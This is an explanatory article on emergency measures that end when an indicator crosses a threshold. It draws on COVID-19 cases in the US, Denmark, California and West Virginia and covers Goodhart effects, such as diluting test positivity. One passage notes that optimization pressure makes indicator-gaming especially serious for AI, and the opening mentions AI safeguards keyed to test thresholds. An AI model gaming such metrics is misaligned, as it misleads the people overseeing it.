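# Metric-Based End Conditions for Emergencies and How They Are Gamed

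## Emergencies that end when a number is reached

An emergency measure is a rule or power that a government adopts for the length of a crisis, such as a stay-at-home order, a closed border or a suspension of ordinary lawmaking. Every such measure needs an end condition, a rule for when it stops. The measure can end on a set date or when a number, such as the weekly rate of new infections or the share of free hospital beds, reaches a stated level. Governments wrote many numerical end conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies and governments now write similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI), under which safeguards tighten or relax when a model's test results cross a set threshold.

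Numbers appeal to lawmakers because many emergencies have no obvious last day. The end of an epidemic is harder to see than the end of a flood. *How epidemics end* (Charters and Heitman, 2021) reviewed research on past epidemics and found that they do not stop suddenly, that the disease itself rarely disappears, and that different groups reach the end at different times. It describes the end as a matter of social and political negotiation as much as of medicine. The historian David Robertson and the pharmacy professor Peter Doshi, as Reason's *When Will the COVID-19 Pandemic End?* reported, pointed out that there is no universal definition of a pandemic's end and asked by what metric anyone would know it was over. The end of a migration surge or a period of danger from AI is no easier to identify, since border crossings fall and rise again, and a model that alarmed people one year may look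 ordinary the next.

The amount of harm does not determine what counts as an emergency either. The Regulatory Review's *What Makes an Emergency?* gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which issued emergency rules in 1994 after helicopter accidents killed 24 people in three years. A federal appeals court accepted the justification. Traffic accidents kill about 36,000 Americans every year but are handled under ordinary law.

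### Four ways to end an emergency

Lawmakers have generally given less thought to how emergencies end than to how they begin. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, calls this the "exit problem": constitutions contain detailed provisions on who may declare an emergency, when and how, but much thinner ones on the return to normal. An emergency can be set to end on a date, by a vote, when an official judges that it is over, or when a number is reached.

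A date is the simplest end condition, because nobody has to measure anything or can move the date by misreporting data. When the U.S. Congress reformed emergency law in 1976, it set all powers that rested on existing national emergencies to end two years after September 14 of that year. But a date doesn't depend on whether the crisis is over. If the crisis continues, the legislature renews the emergency, and renewal easily becomes routine. Johnson describes how France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015, kept renewing it for two years, and wrote several of the powers into permanent law just before it expired. Israel has regularly extended its state of emergency since 1948.

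A vote lets elected representatives weigh costs that no statistic captures, but they may fail to act. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of the U.S. Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, yet the watchdog group POGO, in *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, counted more than 40 still in force in 2024. The Act has a fast track for such votes but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, gives no guidance on how to calculate its deadlines. One chamber also cannot end an emergency alone. On February 11, 2026, the House of Representatives passed *H. J. Res. 72* to end an emergency that the president had declared a year earlier. The Senate referred it to its Finance Committee the next day, according to U.S. Congress records. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would combine a vote with a date, so that an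 emergency would lapse after 20 session days unless Congress enacted its approval.

In May 2023 the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) used his judgement to end the international COVID-19 emergency, determining that the disease had become an established and ongoing health issue. According to PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional body for the Americas, the advisory committee had pointed to falling deaths, falling hospital and intensive care admissions, and high levels of immunity. The decision did not require any of these to reach a set level. An official who relies on judgement can consider evidence that nobody foresaw and discount a figure that has become unreliable. But outsiders can neither predict nor check the decision, and in many governments the official who decides also holds the emergency powers.

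Ending an emergency when a number is reached is meant to fix that drawback. People can watch the number and plan, and the powers should last only as long as the problem that justified them. The O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, argued during the pandemic that governments should take threshold rates of COVID-19 into account when lifting states of emergency, and noted that some had lifted restrictions on movement but kept the state of emergency. However, someone has to find a quantity that tracks the crisis and keep measuring it, and everyone affected by the emergency measure gains an interest in the reading. Numbers are still rarely used to end whole legal emergencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), another reform bill, would end a national emergency by time limit, Act of Congress or presidential proclamation, but not by a statistic.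 A number can also be combined with a backstop date, on which the measure lapses unless renewed, whatever the reading.

### The White House criteria of April 2020

On April 16, 2020 the US government published a numerical end condition for the first pandemic restrictions, or something close to one. The White House's *Opening Up America Again* contained "gating criteria" for a state or region to satisfy before it began to reopen in three phases:

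- Symptoms: a downward trajectory, within a 14-day period, in reports of both influenza-like illness and COVID-like illness.
- Cases: a downward trajectory, within a 14-day period, in either documented cases or positive tests as a share of all tests, the latter with a flat or increasing volume of tests.
- Hospitals: the capacity to treat all patients without crisis care, and a robust testing programme for at-risk healthcare workers.

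A state had to meet the criteria again, with no evidence of a rebound, before entering phase two, and once more before phase three. The White House described "clear benchmarks" and "verifiable metrics" in a fact sheet of the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Is Beginning the Next Phase In Our Fight* (2020).

That description was generous, because the only figure in the criteria is the 14 days. They required a "downward trajectory" without specifying how far cases had to fall, what level they had to reach, how to average them or whether to allow for a bad day, so a state that went from 1,000 daily cases to 990 could argue that it qualified. The 14-day requirement was also ambiguous. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told reporters that cases must have a downward trajectory "for 14 days", according to the transcript in *Dr. Birx exerpt from 4/16/20 Coronavirus Task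 Force Briefing* (2020). A one-week fall would meet the written requirement, "within a 14-day period", but not the one Birx described. State and local officials could also tailor the criteria to local circumstances, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Issues Guidance on “Opening Up America Again”* (2020), advised clients that the guidelines did not have the force of law.

In May the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, supplied many of the missing figures. The CDC (2020) compared cases at the start and end of the 14 days, using a 3-day average and a smoothed curve. A low plateau, defined as fewer than 10 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks, also qualified. Hospital beds had to be less than 80% full for phase one, 75% for phase two and 70% for phase three. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, could be at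 most 20%, 15% and 10% for the same phases. The agency still allowed cases to rise for up to five consecutive days within a decline, but in the next sentence it defined five consecutive days of increase as a rebound. It also acknowledged that the disease indicators did not require infections to fall to any absolute level.

The wording of the case criteria greatly affected how many states met them. In early May, when 27 states had begun to reopen, Tolbert, Kates and Levitt found in *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America* that only nine met the criteria, which they read as requiring cases and positivity both to be falling and positivity to be no higher than 10%. With the "or" that the White House actually wrote, 19 states pass on the same figures.

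### The parts of a numerical end condition

A simple model covers these rules and most others like them. There is a true state, X, which nobody observes directly: how many people are infected this week. There is an indicator, M, the measured quantity, which reads the true state with some error, e. The rule sets a threshold, c, and an averaging window of w days. On day t:

M(t) = X(t) + e(t)

The measure ends when the average of M over the last w days is at or below c.

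A rule that ends an emergency when an indicator reaches a threshold is called a trigger, as is a rule that starts a measure that way. The White House criteria were a trigger whose only threshold was the indicator's previous reading, and their time window was uncertain.

The rule owner is the authority that can change the indicator, the threshold or the window. A bound party is a person or body whose freedom, money or power depends on whether the trigger fires. In 2020 the governors were the rule owners in practice, and the bound parties included restaurant owners, their employees and hospitals that had stopped elective surgery. The same person or body can hold both roles. A governor who would answer to voters for a closed economy controlled the rule and also had a stake in the reading. Some bound parties, such as an agency that gains money or authority from the emergency, do better if the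 reading stays high.

People can interfere with a rule like this at six points.

| Point | What someone can do | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the indicator | Count different events, or test different people | Rule owner, measuring agency |
| Reports behind the reading | Withhold, delay or falsify them | Bound parties that supply data |
| Averaging window | Pick the dates or length that show the wanted trend | Rule owner, measuring agency |
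| Threshold | Move it towards or away from the current reading | Rule owner |
| Decision | Act, or refuse to act, regardless of the reading | Rule owner |
| Conditions that produce the reading | Hold the number up or down while the measure lasts | Whoever operates the measure |

Only the second requires anyone to conceal or invent data. The rest are possible with accurate records.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

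Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who was writing about monetary policy. The UK authorities had adopted a new approach to it in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, a reprint of the original paper) calls the experience that followed troublesome. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is ...". Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* reports that he described this as a throwaway remark. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that the regularity may be real rather than a coincidence and still depend on the institutions that operated while the data came in.

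The psychologist Donald Campbell put more weight on people's motives. Campbell's law is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second half of the law, which people often forget, is that the indicator will also tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A testing site that turned away the people most likely to be infected, to keep its district's figures low, would show both effects, since the number would be wrong and the sick would go untested. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both laws and notes that Campbell's arguably came first.

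In a Goodhart effect, an indicator tracks what it stands for less closely once decisions depend on it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The CDC's notes on the 2020 criteria help illustrate three of them.

Regressional effects come from noise alone. Places chosen for their low readings tend to be places where measurement error pushed the reading down. Suppose true infection rates across many small counties average 50 per 100,000. If the true rates and the errors both follow bell curves and vary equally, a county with a reading of 20 has an expected true rate of 35, halfway back to the average. The CDC warned that daily figures fluctuate most in small populations. Better data shrink this effect, but it remains with any inexact indicator.

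In the extremal case, the indicator has moved into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a wind gauge in a storm stronger than the gauge was designed for. The pandemic equivalent was test positivity above about 25%, which the CDC took as a sign that only people very likely to be infected could get a test. Documented cases there can level off because the tests have run out.

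Causal effects arise when the authority's own action changes the relationship between the metric and the emergency. A state might test 1,000 people with symptoms and find 200 infected, a positivity of 20%. If it then opens drive-through sites and tests another 1,000 people, mostly healthy, of whom 20 are infected, overall positivity drops to 11%. That is low enough to meet the CDC's limit for phase two, though the epidemic has not changed. The CDC therefore advised using positivity as an indicator of disease activity only while testing per head was stable. The White House text required a "flat or increasing" volume of tests, which guards against a state cutting testing to hide cases but allows the expansion that worried the CDC, and which the federal government was then pursuing for good reasons.

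An adversarial effect needs a second party with its own aims. Hospitals supplied the occupancy data, and under the White House plan they could resume elective surgery in phase one. A hospital with 850 patients in 1,000 beds is 85% full. If it also lists 70 beds it has no nurses to staff, it is 79% full on paper and under the limit. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents whose aims the regulator overlooked from agents the regulator itself gave an incentive, as in the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A published end condition gives such an incentive to everyone bound by the emergency rules. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of these effects depends on how much effort goes into optimizing the indicator, which is why they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

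### Gaming, honest error and honest revision

The four mechanisms classify effects by how they happen, not by motive. A governor might expand testing to find the sick or to bring positivity under the limit, and the effect on positivity would be the same. The most useful vocabulary for motive comes from *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of waiting-time and other targets in English hospitals and clinics. It defines gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes hitting the target and missing the point. It separates "honest triers", who do not advertise their failures but do not fiddle the data either, from "reactive gamers", who broadly share the aims of those who set the targets but will game the system given a reason and an opportunity. In its example of reactive gaming, a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many local health bodies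 to refuse bookings further ahead than that. Reactive gamers seem to us the most likely type in an emergency, because a mayor can sincerely want the epidemic to end and also want the shops to reopen quickly.

Honest error can also end a measure wrongly. The CDC found that a case typically reached it 8 to 10 days after symptoms began, so the most recent days in a chart of cases by date of onset are always incomplete and the curve appears to bend down. It suggested leaving those days out. An official who does not know this may see a decline and reopen in good faith, but knowingly keeping the incomplete days because they help is gaming the window.

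Honest revision can look like gaming because the authority changes the rule during the emergency. In February 2022 the CDC replaced its main local COVID-19 indicators. According to *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022), it assessed candidates against stated criteria and gave reasons for those it dropped: deaths lag behind infections and are too few in small areas for stable estimates, and the emergency department data covered only 71% of departments. Anyone who disagreed could dispute those reasons. It is fair to ask whether an authority would have made such a change if the current reading had been on the other side of the threshold, but nobody can tell from the reading alone. Bevan and Hood similarly argue that a central authority that sees only that a target was met cannot tell whether performance was good, unmeasured work was neglected, or the data were manipulated.

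## How a reading becomes a decision to end

On April 12, 2021 Denmark began to close and reopen small areas by rule, without an official judging each case. The areas were parishes, the country's smallest administrative units, of which there were 2,142. Epidemikommissionen (2021), the commission that advised ministers on epidemic rules, recommended three thresholds for a parish, each covering seven days of tests:

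- 400 cases per 100,000 residents
- 20 cases
- test positivity of 2%

A parish that reached all three thresholds had to close its schools, after-school clubs, sports halls and cultural venues. It could reopen them after seven days in a row without reaching all three on the same day. The national infectious disease institute published every parish's figures daily, so a mayor or a parent could see how close the parish was.

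### Data cut-off and averaging window

Ølgod, a parish in western Denmark, reached the thresholds on April 21, closed on April 22 and reopened on April 28, according to Sundhedsministeriet's *Statusnotat* (2021), the health ministry's review of the first two months. Results for the latest three days were generally incomplete, so the rule used tests taken from nine to three days before the calculation. The reading that closed Ølgod therefore included no tests taken after April 18. A rule's data cut-off is the last day whose data it uses.

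A cut-off avoids the false decline that late reports produce, which the CDC had warned about in 2020, but it makes the reading out of date. The midpoint of the Danish window was six days before the calculation. In a parish where infections were halving every week, the rate six days earlier had been about 1.8 times the current one, so the parish stayed closed longer than up-to-date figures would have justified. Where infections were doubling every week, the current rate was about 1.8 times the reading, so a parish could reopen on a low reading after infections had started to rise again.

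If the law does not fix the cut-off date, the measuring agency can move it without changing the law. The first legal text for Danish-language schools, Lovtidende's *Bekendtgørelse om ændring af bekendtgørelse om lukning og genåbning*, referred only to the past seven days. Its replacement less than three weeks later, Udlændinge- og Integrationsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om lukning og genåbning samt andre særlige restriktioner* (2021), specified a period from nine days before the calculation to three days before it.

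A seven-day averaging window is sensible because people took far fewer tests at weekends, and any seven consecutive days include each day of the week once. The average still varies a lot by chance in a place as small as a parish.

### Thresholds, chance and the number of days required

In a parish of 5,000 people, 400 cases per 100,000 is 20 cases, so the first two thresholds coincide. Suppose that infection there is common enough to produce 25 detected cases in an average week. If cases occur independently of one another, the weekly count K follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events happen in a fixed time. The probability of a count below 20 is:

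P(K ≤ 19) = Σ (k = 0 to 19) e^(−25) · 25^k / k! ≈ 0.13

About 13% of readings would fall below the threshold by chance. The real figure is probably higher, because infections cluster in households and classrooms. *Test-justerede incidenser på kommuneniveau* (2021), a methods note from the infectious disease institute Statens Serum Institut, found that daily positive tests varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

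A rule owner can reduce this error, but doing so delays some justified endings. With a 14-day window, the same parish would average 50 cases against a threshold of 40 and would fall below it by chance about 6% of the time, but the midpoint of the window would be three and a half days older. Denmark instead required seven low readings in a row. Consecutive readings share six of their seven days, so seven of them are much weaker evidence than seven separate weeks. But the first and last share only one day, and the probability that both fall below 20 is about 2.5%. The probability for all seven is even lower, although a parish that stays closed could still meet the condition by chance on any later day.

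Opinions differ on how long a decline should last before restrictions ease. *Exit strategies from lockdowns due to COVID-19*, a research review, favoured at least two weeks of falling cases after the peak, but 76% of the studies it included were modelling exercises.

A single reading was enough to close a Danish parish. A parish of 5,000 with a true average of 15 cases a week has a 12% chance of showing a weekly count of 20 or more on any given day. According to the ministry's dates, Ølgod and two other parishes, Jerne and Sønderbro, reopened exactly seven days after reaching the thresholds. This implies that no later reading reached all three thresholds, and that one day's figures had closed each parish for a week. That may be reasonable if the authority considers a missed outbreak worse than an unnecessary closure.

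The seven-day requirement lapsed when the executive order behind the scheme expired, so the four parishes that were still closed could reopen at once. DKNYT's *Onsdag genåbner landets fire nedlukkede sogne* reported that one of them had completed five of the seven days and two others only four.

Hysteresis, which here means setting the reopening threshold below the closing one, reduces the same error. The Danish rule used the same values for both. If it had closed the example parish at 20 cases but reopened it only below 15, a parish with a true average of 25 would have passed by chance about 1% of the time instead of 13%. But a parish that had really improved, to an average of 17, would have passed on 28% of days instead of 74%. Without a gap between the thresholds, a parish near them can switch back and forth, as Fredens in the town of Herning did. It reopened on April 24, reached the thresholds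 again on April 25 and closed the next day.

### Combining several indicators

A Danish parish had to reach all three thresholds to close, so it needed to fall below only one of them to begin the count towards reopening. This makes a closure much easier to end than if all three indicators had to fall. If each indicator had a 13% chance of a false low reading, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false low reading would be 34%, compared with 0.2% for all three. The Danish indicators all depended on the same count of cases, so their errors were not independent and the difference would have been smaller.

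The commission's document gave two versions of the reopening test. Under the first, a parish had to stay below the threshold on the same one of three indicators for a week. Under the second, it had to be below the threshold on at least one indicator each day, but the indicator could change. A parish that was below only the case threshold for four days and then only the positivity threshold for three would fail the first version and pass the second, which is the one the health ministry described in its review.

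Anyone who wants a closure to end can therefore work on whichever indicator is easiest to change. In Denmark that was probably positivity. *Automated local lockdowns for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic control* (Espenhain, Ethelberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that residents were taking around 20,000 tests a week per 100,000 people that spring, or about 1,000 in a parish of 5,000. With 25 cases, such a parish has an incidence of 500 per 100,000 and a positivity of 2.5%. It would have to prevent at least six infections to get below 20 cases, but it can get below 2% positivity by testing another 400 people, most of them healthy. If those tests find one more case, positivity falls to 1.9% (26 in 1,400), and the parish begins its seven days with a higher incidence than before.

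There is little sign that municipalities did this to escape a closure. In the parishes that closed in 2021, the median testing rate around the closure was 356 tests a week per 2,000 residents, slightly below the 371 in the parishes Espenhain and colleagues compared them with. The plan did include extra testing to control outbreaks, and *Short, stringent lockdowns halted SARS-CoV-2 transmissions in Danish municipalities* describes positivity falling sharply in North Jutland in November 2020 as daily tests rose from about 2,500 to 9,500.

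California combined its indicators the other way round. From August 30, 2020, its Blueprint for a Safer Economy placed every county in one of four tiers of restrictions, based on its positivity and daily cases per 100,000 people. CalChamber Alert's *State Releases Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020) reported that a county had to meet the criteria for both indicators to move to a looser tier, while either one could send it back. The thresholds below come from Sacramento County's *California's Color-Coded County Tier System*, and the timing details from the California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*.

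| Part of the trigger | Danish parish, April 2021 | California county, from August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data cut-off | 3 days before the calculation | 7 days before |
| Averaging window | 7 days | 7 days |
| Thresholds | 400 cases per 100,000 a week; 20 cases; 2% positivity | To leave the strictest tier: 7 cases per 100,000 a day; 8% positivity |
| Time required to ease | 7 daily readings in a row | 2 weekly readings in a row, after at least 3 weeks in the tier |
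| Hysteresis | None | None |
| Indicators needed to ease | Any one of three | Both |
| Indicators needed to tighten | All three | Either one |

California's rule was harder to satisfy by luck or by effort on one indicator, but it eased restrictions slowly and could tighten them quickly in response to random variation. A county could loosen by only one tier at a time, so moving from the strictest tier to the loosest took at least nine weeks. In the smallest counties, one case a week for two weeks could force a move out of the loosest tier. The state eventually added a separate test, based on the absolute number of cases, for counties with fewer than 106,000 residents. It also let a county that would otherwise have moved back keep its tier if the latest ten days of data showed stability or improvement.

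The weekly timetable was too slow when cases rose quickly, so during the winter 2020–21 surge the State of California's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2021) allowed the health department to reassign counties on any day of the week and to move them back more than one tier.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Denmark's threshold of 400 cases a week is about 57 a day, eight times California's 7. But the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because Denmark ran 20,000 tests a week per 100,000 people, about nine times the rate in the median Californian county in April 2021.

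Extra testing of mostly healthy people lowers positivity, but it also finds more cases and so raises incidence. As Statens Serum Institut pointed out, the two indicators can then move in opposite directions while the amount of infection stays the same. For whole municipalities, Denmark therefore used test-adjusted incidence, an estimate of how many cases a standard amount of testing would have found. The method assumes that the number of positive tests, P, depends on the number of tests, T, and on an index of infection, I:

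P = I · T^β

The exponent β describes how much extra testing finds. If β is 0, additional tests find no additional cases. If β is 1, twice as many tests find twice as many cases, as they would in a random sample. The standard amount of testing is a fixed share, ν, of the N residents each day, which the institute set at 1.7%. Replacing T with νN gives the adjusted number of positives:

P_adj = P · (νN / T)^β

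Suppose a municipality tests 3.4% of its residents a day, twice the standard, and finds 310 cases a week per 100,000. With the exponent β at 0.55, the institute's estimate for early 2021, the adjustment multiplies 310 by 0.68 and gives 212, which is above the municipal threshold of 200, so the municipality closes. With the institute's estimate for June to October 2020, which was 0.7, the result is 191 and the municipality stays open. The exponent fell because more people were taking routine tests without a particular reason to suspect infection. A rule that uses it therefore needs statisticians to keep re-estimating it, and few of the people bound by the rule can check their work.

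Parishes had no such adjustment. If β was 0.55 in the example parish with 1,000 tests and 25 cases, cutting tests to 600 would reduce the count to about 19 and raise positivity from 2.5% to about 3%. The closure could therefore have ended because testing increased, which lowers positivity, or because it decreased, which lowers the case count.

California used a simpler correction, which it adopted partly to avoid discouraging counties from testing. It multiplied a county's case rate by a factor that fell in a straight line from 1.4 for a county with no tests to 1 at the state median, and then to 0.5 for a county with twice the median or more. When San Luis Obispo county disputed its figures, the California Department of Public Health (2021) showed a factor of 0.840, based on 416.1 daily tests per 100,000 in the county and a state median of 315.05:

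1 − 0.5 × (416.1 − 315.05) / 315.05 = 0.840

Anyone with a calculator can repeat the adjustment. The drawback is that a county's adjusted rate depends on how much the other counties test, since their testing determines the median.

### Did the Danish closures bring the readings down?

Espenhain and colleagues studied 32 closures in 30 parishes between April and August 2021. For each closure they looked for up to five control parishes within 30 kilometres, choosing those with the most similar incidence in the week before. They then compared the trends over the three weeks before the closure and the two weeks after it.

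Over two weeks, incidence fell by 78% in the closed parishes and by 65% in the control parishes. The researchers attributed the difference of 13 percentage points to the closures, which they estimated had prevented about 150 cases. Without the control parishes for comparison, the closures would have appeared to cut cases by 52% a week rather than 12%.

Most of the decline would therefore probably have happened without the closure, and its timing supports this. A closure should take at least one incubation period, four or five days, to affect the number of cases. But the seven-day count peaked on average 2.5 days before the closure began. In the control parishes, it peaked on average 2 days before the same date.

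One possible explanation is that residents and local politicians, who could watch their parish approach the thresholds, met fewer people or tested more to avoid a closure. The health ministry reported that municipalities with rising incidence added testing and contact tracing, often after daily talks with the Danish Patient Safety Authority. Several municipalities that came close to the threshold but never closed had incidence curves much like those of municipalities that did close. If this explanation is right, the published rule reduced infections partly through the threat of closure, and a comparison that starts on the day of closure misses some of the rule's effect.

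The fall in incidence after a closure may reflect regression to the mean, which also underlies regressional Goodhart effects, rather than an effect of the rule. Readings extreme enough to close a small parish would tend to fall afterwards whatever anyone did. The ministry itself raised this possibility and calculated that, because of the data cut-off, the reading that closed a parish described the situation about four days before the closure, roughly when average incidence peaked.

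Outbreaks in places such as schools and sports clubs also rise quickly and then decline naturally as fewer people are left to infect. Espenhain and colleagues repeated the analysis with control parishes 30 to 70 kilometres away, where fear of a local closure should have had less influence. Incidence there also peaked shortly before the closure date. They concluded that the natural course of outbreaks might explain part of the decline in the controls.

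The control parishes don't fully rule out regression to the mean, because their incidence in the week before closure was only 45% of that in the closed parishes. The closed parishes had more random variation to lose, so regression to the mean could account for some of the 13 points too. The researchers found no significant relationship between the change in trend and how close a parish was to the incidence threshold, but 32 closures are not many for such a test. Some of the researchers also worked at the institute that had recommended the thresholds, and one of them, Lasse Engbo Christiansen, was among the experts who advised the commission on revising them that April, according to Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet (2021). The data are public, so others can repeat the analysis. The closures probably had a real but small effect.

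The health ministry had been more confident in June 2021. It argued that no closure had exceeded 12 days, and that the closures would have lasted much longer if they had not worked. The 65% fall in parishes that stayed open undermines that argument. Four of the closures also lasted only two to five days because the thresholds rose on April 30.

Espenhain and colleagues suggested that transparent criteria set in advance may have encouraged the public to comply. This is plausible, but they did not measure compliance. They also noted that parish boundaries did not match school districts, which made the closures harder to explain. The experts who advised the commission had asked for better public communication about why the rule took that form.

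### RAND's test of California's thresholds

A rule can be precise, well measured and still have a poor threshold. Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, a study led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, tested rules like California's by simulation. The model had six levels of restrictions, from none to a stay-at-home order that exempted essential workers. Until vaccination reached a set share of the population, the level depended on p, the estimated share of people infected:

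level = min(1,000 · x · p, 5) + 1

The researchers call x the level of caution. When x is higher, it takes fewer infections to trigger restrictions, so raising x works like lowering the threshold. California's criterion of 7 daily cases per 100,000 corresponds to an x of about 5, if the disease lasts 14 days.

They compared 78 strategies, which either kept x constant, reduced it on a preset date, or reduced it gradually as more people were vaccinated. They ran each strategy in 20,000 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how easily new variants spread, how many people accepted vaccination and how long immunity lasted. They scored strategies by regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best result that any of the 78 achieved in the same future. They scored deaths and days under restrictions separately, using the 75th percentile of regret for each, which is the level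 a strategy stayed within in three-quarters of the futures.

| Strategy | Regret: deaths per 100,000 | Regret: days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant x of 6, similar to California's original rule | 12 | 238 |
| x of 6, halved on March 10, 2021 | 24 | 211 |
| x of 12, reduced around 50% vaccination | 8 | 232 |
| Constant x of 24, the most cautious | 0 | 252 |

Starting at 12 and relaxing with vaccination did better than the constant rule on both deaths and days. For every constant rule except the strictest and the loosest, some strategy with a changing threshold did better on both measures. Relaxing was not enough by itself, since the strategy that began at 6 and halved it in March doubled the regret in deaths. The better strategies started more cautiously than California did.

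Because the most vulnerable people were vaccinated first, the average infection became less deadly, and a case threshold that was right in January was too strict by summer. California came to a similar view and announced in March 2021 that it would raise the boundary of its strictest tier from 7 to 10 daily cases per 100,000 once residents of its most disadvantaged areas had received two million vaccine doses. Nascimento de Lima, Vardavas and colleagues (2022) welcomed the change in *Reopening Under Uncertainty*, a shorter account of the RAND work.

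These results support thresholds that change on a schedule announced in advance. They don't support letting an authority change a threshold after seeing the reading, because the simulated authorities followed their rules exactly and nobody in the model had a reason to alter the figures. The researchers tested only rules based on cases. They noted that hospital admissions and deaths depend less on how many people get tested and reflect changes in the danger of the disease more directly, but respond late to a sudden surge.

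## Changing how the indicator is measured

A rule owner can change the result by changing what the indicator counts, even if the threshold stays the same. West Virginia did this several times in the autumn of 2020 with the map it used to decide which counties could open their schools.

### West Virginia's school map

Governor Jim Justice announced the map on August 14, 2020. His advisers borrowed the design from the Harvard Global Health Institute, whose scale sorts counties into green, yellow, orange and red by daily new cases per 100,000 people, with limits at 1, 10 and 25. Green and yellow counties could teach in person, while orange and red ones had to teach remotely. According to the news site Mountain State Spotlight, the state first set the limits for green and yellow at 7 and 15. It adopted Harvard's limits for orange and red after Ben Salango, Justice's opponent in that year's election,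 accused him of "fudging the numbers".

The state also counted fewer cases than Harvard did. It left out prisoners and nursing home residents because it did not consider them "in the community", and until August 17 it counted workers at those institutions as half a case each. When nearly 14% of the inmates at a prison in Fayette County caught the virus, the state's rate for the county was just over 10, barely orange. Harvard counted nearly five times as many cases, which made the county deep red. Thomas Tsai, a member of the Harvard team, objected that an outbreak in a prison can reach a school through a shared linen supplier, for example. Several days after the prison reported its outbreak, the county's health director described "a major upswing of community transmission".

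On September 15 Justice added a gold level for counties with 10 to 14.9 cases, which had been orange, and let their schools open. The same announcement that moved this threshold also changed the measurement. The state would now calculate each county's test positivity as well as its case rate and use whichever gave the better colour (West Virginia Governor's Office, *COVID-19 UPDATE*, 2020). Five counties turned gold that day and could reopen their schools the next morning. On September 25, according to the governor's release in My Buckhannon, the state also let a positivity of 8% or less move a county from red to orange, so a county was now red only if it did badly on both measures.

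The release also lets us estimate how much the new method mattered. West Virginia ran a second map, for information only, which used case rates alone until it added positivity on September 25. The West Virginia Governor's Office reported that this map had 16 green counties and eight orange ones on September 23. Two days later, with positivity included, it had 38 green and four orange, even though active cases in the state had risen from 3,464 to 3,655. New data may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all 22 additional green counties.

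### How extra tests dilute positivity

A county of 20,000 people with 6 new cases a day, or 42 a week, would have 30 cases per 100,000 a day, which is red. The table gives the state's final limits and the number of weekly tests at which 42 positives would put the county in each colour.

| Colour | Schools | Daily cases per 100,000 | Or positivity | Tests a week needed with 42 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
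| Green | Open | 3 or fewer | 3% or less | 1,400 |
| Yellow | Open | 3.1 to 9.9 | 4% or less | 1,050 |
| Gold | Open, with more restrictions | 10 to 14.9 | 5% or less | 840 |
| Orange | Remote | 15 to 24.9 | 8% or less | 525 |
| Red | Remote | 25 or more | Above 8% | Fewer than 525 |

A county that finds 42 positives in 840 tests has a positivity of 5%, and its schools can open. Raising the number of tests to 1,500 without finding more positives lowers positivity to 2.8% and turns the county green, the same rating as a county with almost no infection.

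In practice, 660 more tests would find some more cases. With the Danish exponent of 0.55, positives would rise from 42 to about 58, which would put positivity at 3.9% and make the county yellow instead of green. Its colour would still improve by one level, even though its recorded case rate would rise to 41.

Testing the same healthy people repeatedly avoids even this complication. The county needs 560 more negative results to go from gold to green, and 80 healthy people testing daily for a week would supply them. Mountain State Spotlight reported that a school board member in Putnam County took two tests in two days and wrote on Facebook, "I'll go every day if that's what it takes". Clay Marsh, the medical school dean who served as West Virginia's "coronavirus czar", responded that the state did not support repetitive testing "only focused at driving negative tests". Cyrus Shahpar, an epidemiologist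 formerly at the CDC, suggested that the state also report positivity with each person counted once. Marsh said the state was working on it but had no automated system that could easily identify each person.

The governor had been encouraging people to think about testing this way. On September 21 the West Virginia Governor's Office quoted him as saying that more testing would "significantly help your numbers" and that Cabell County had moved into the green by doing it. Two days later he told residents of Kanawha County, which has the state's largest school system, that their positivity was 5.6%, that anything below 5% would make them gold, and that they had "got to go get tested". Both times, he also said the tests would find people who didn't know they were infected. We see no reason to doubt that he wanted both to find those people and to improve the numbers. Testing rose from 3,710 tests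 on September 15 to a record of nearly 10,000 on October 1.

The worked example is plausible. Ogden Newspapers' *Following the Coronavirus* once reported that Hancock County had 82.31 daily cases per 100,000 and a positivity of 4.38%. The latest school map had classed the county as gold. Its case rate was more than three times the limit for red, but its positivity was low enough to keep it gold.

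Statewide figures diverged too. On a Monday in late October, the West Virginia Governor's Office reported a daily positivity of 1.28%, down from 3.85% the Friday before, and a record 215 people in hospital. Hospitalizations had risen 22% in a week, according to Ogden Newspapers. One day's positivity means little, and hospital figures lag infections. But the state's estimated transmission rate, the average number of people each infected person infects, had also risen, to 1.08.

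### The state's defence and the critics' reply

West Virginia added positivity because, under the original rule, a county could improve its colour by testing fewer people. According to West Virginia Daily News' *W.Va. Adds Fifth Color to County Map System*, Marsh said that the model had begun "working in the opposite direction" because testing fell markedly as counties moved up the scale. He attributed the drop to a belief that fewer tests would bring them back down. Justice described local decision-makers as reasoning that "the more we test, the more we hurt ourselves". Cutting testing is more dangerous than diluting positivity, because sick residents do not find out that they are sick.

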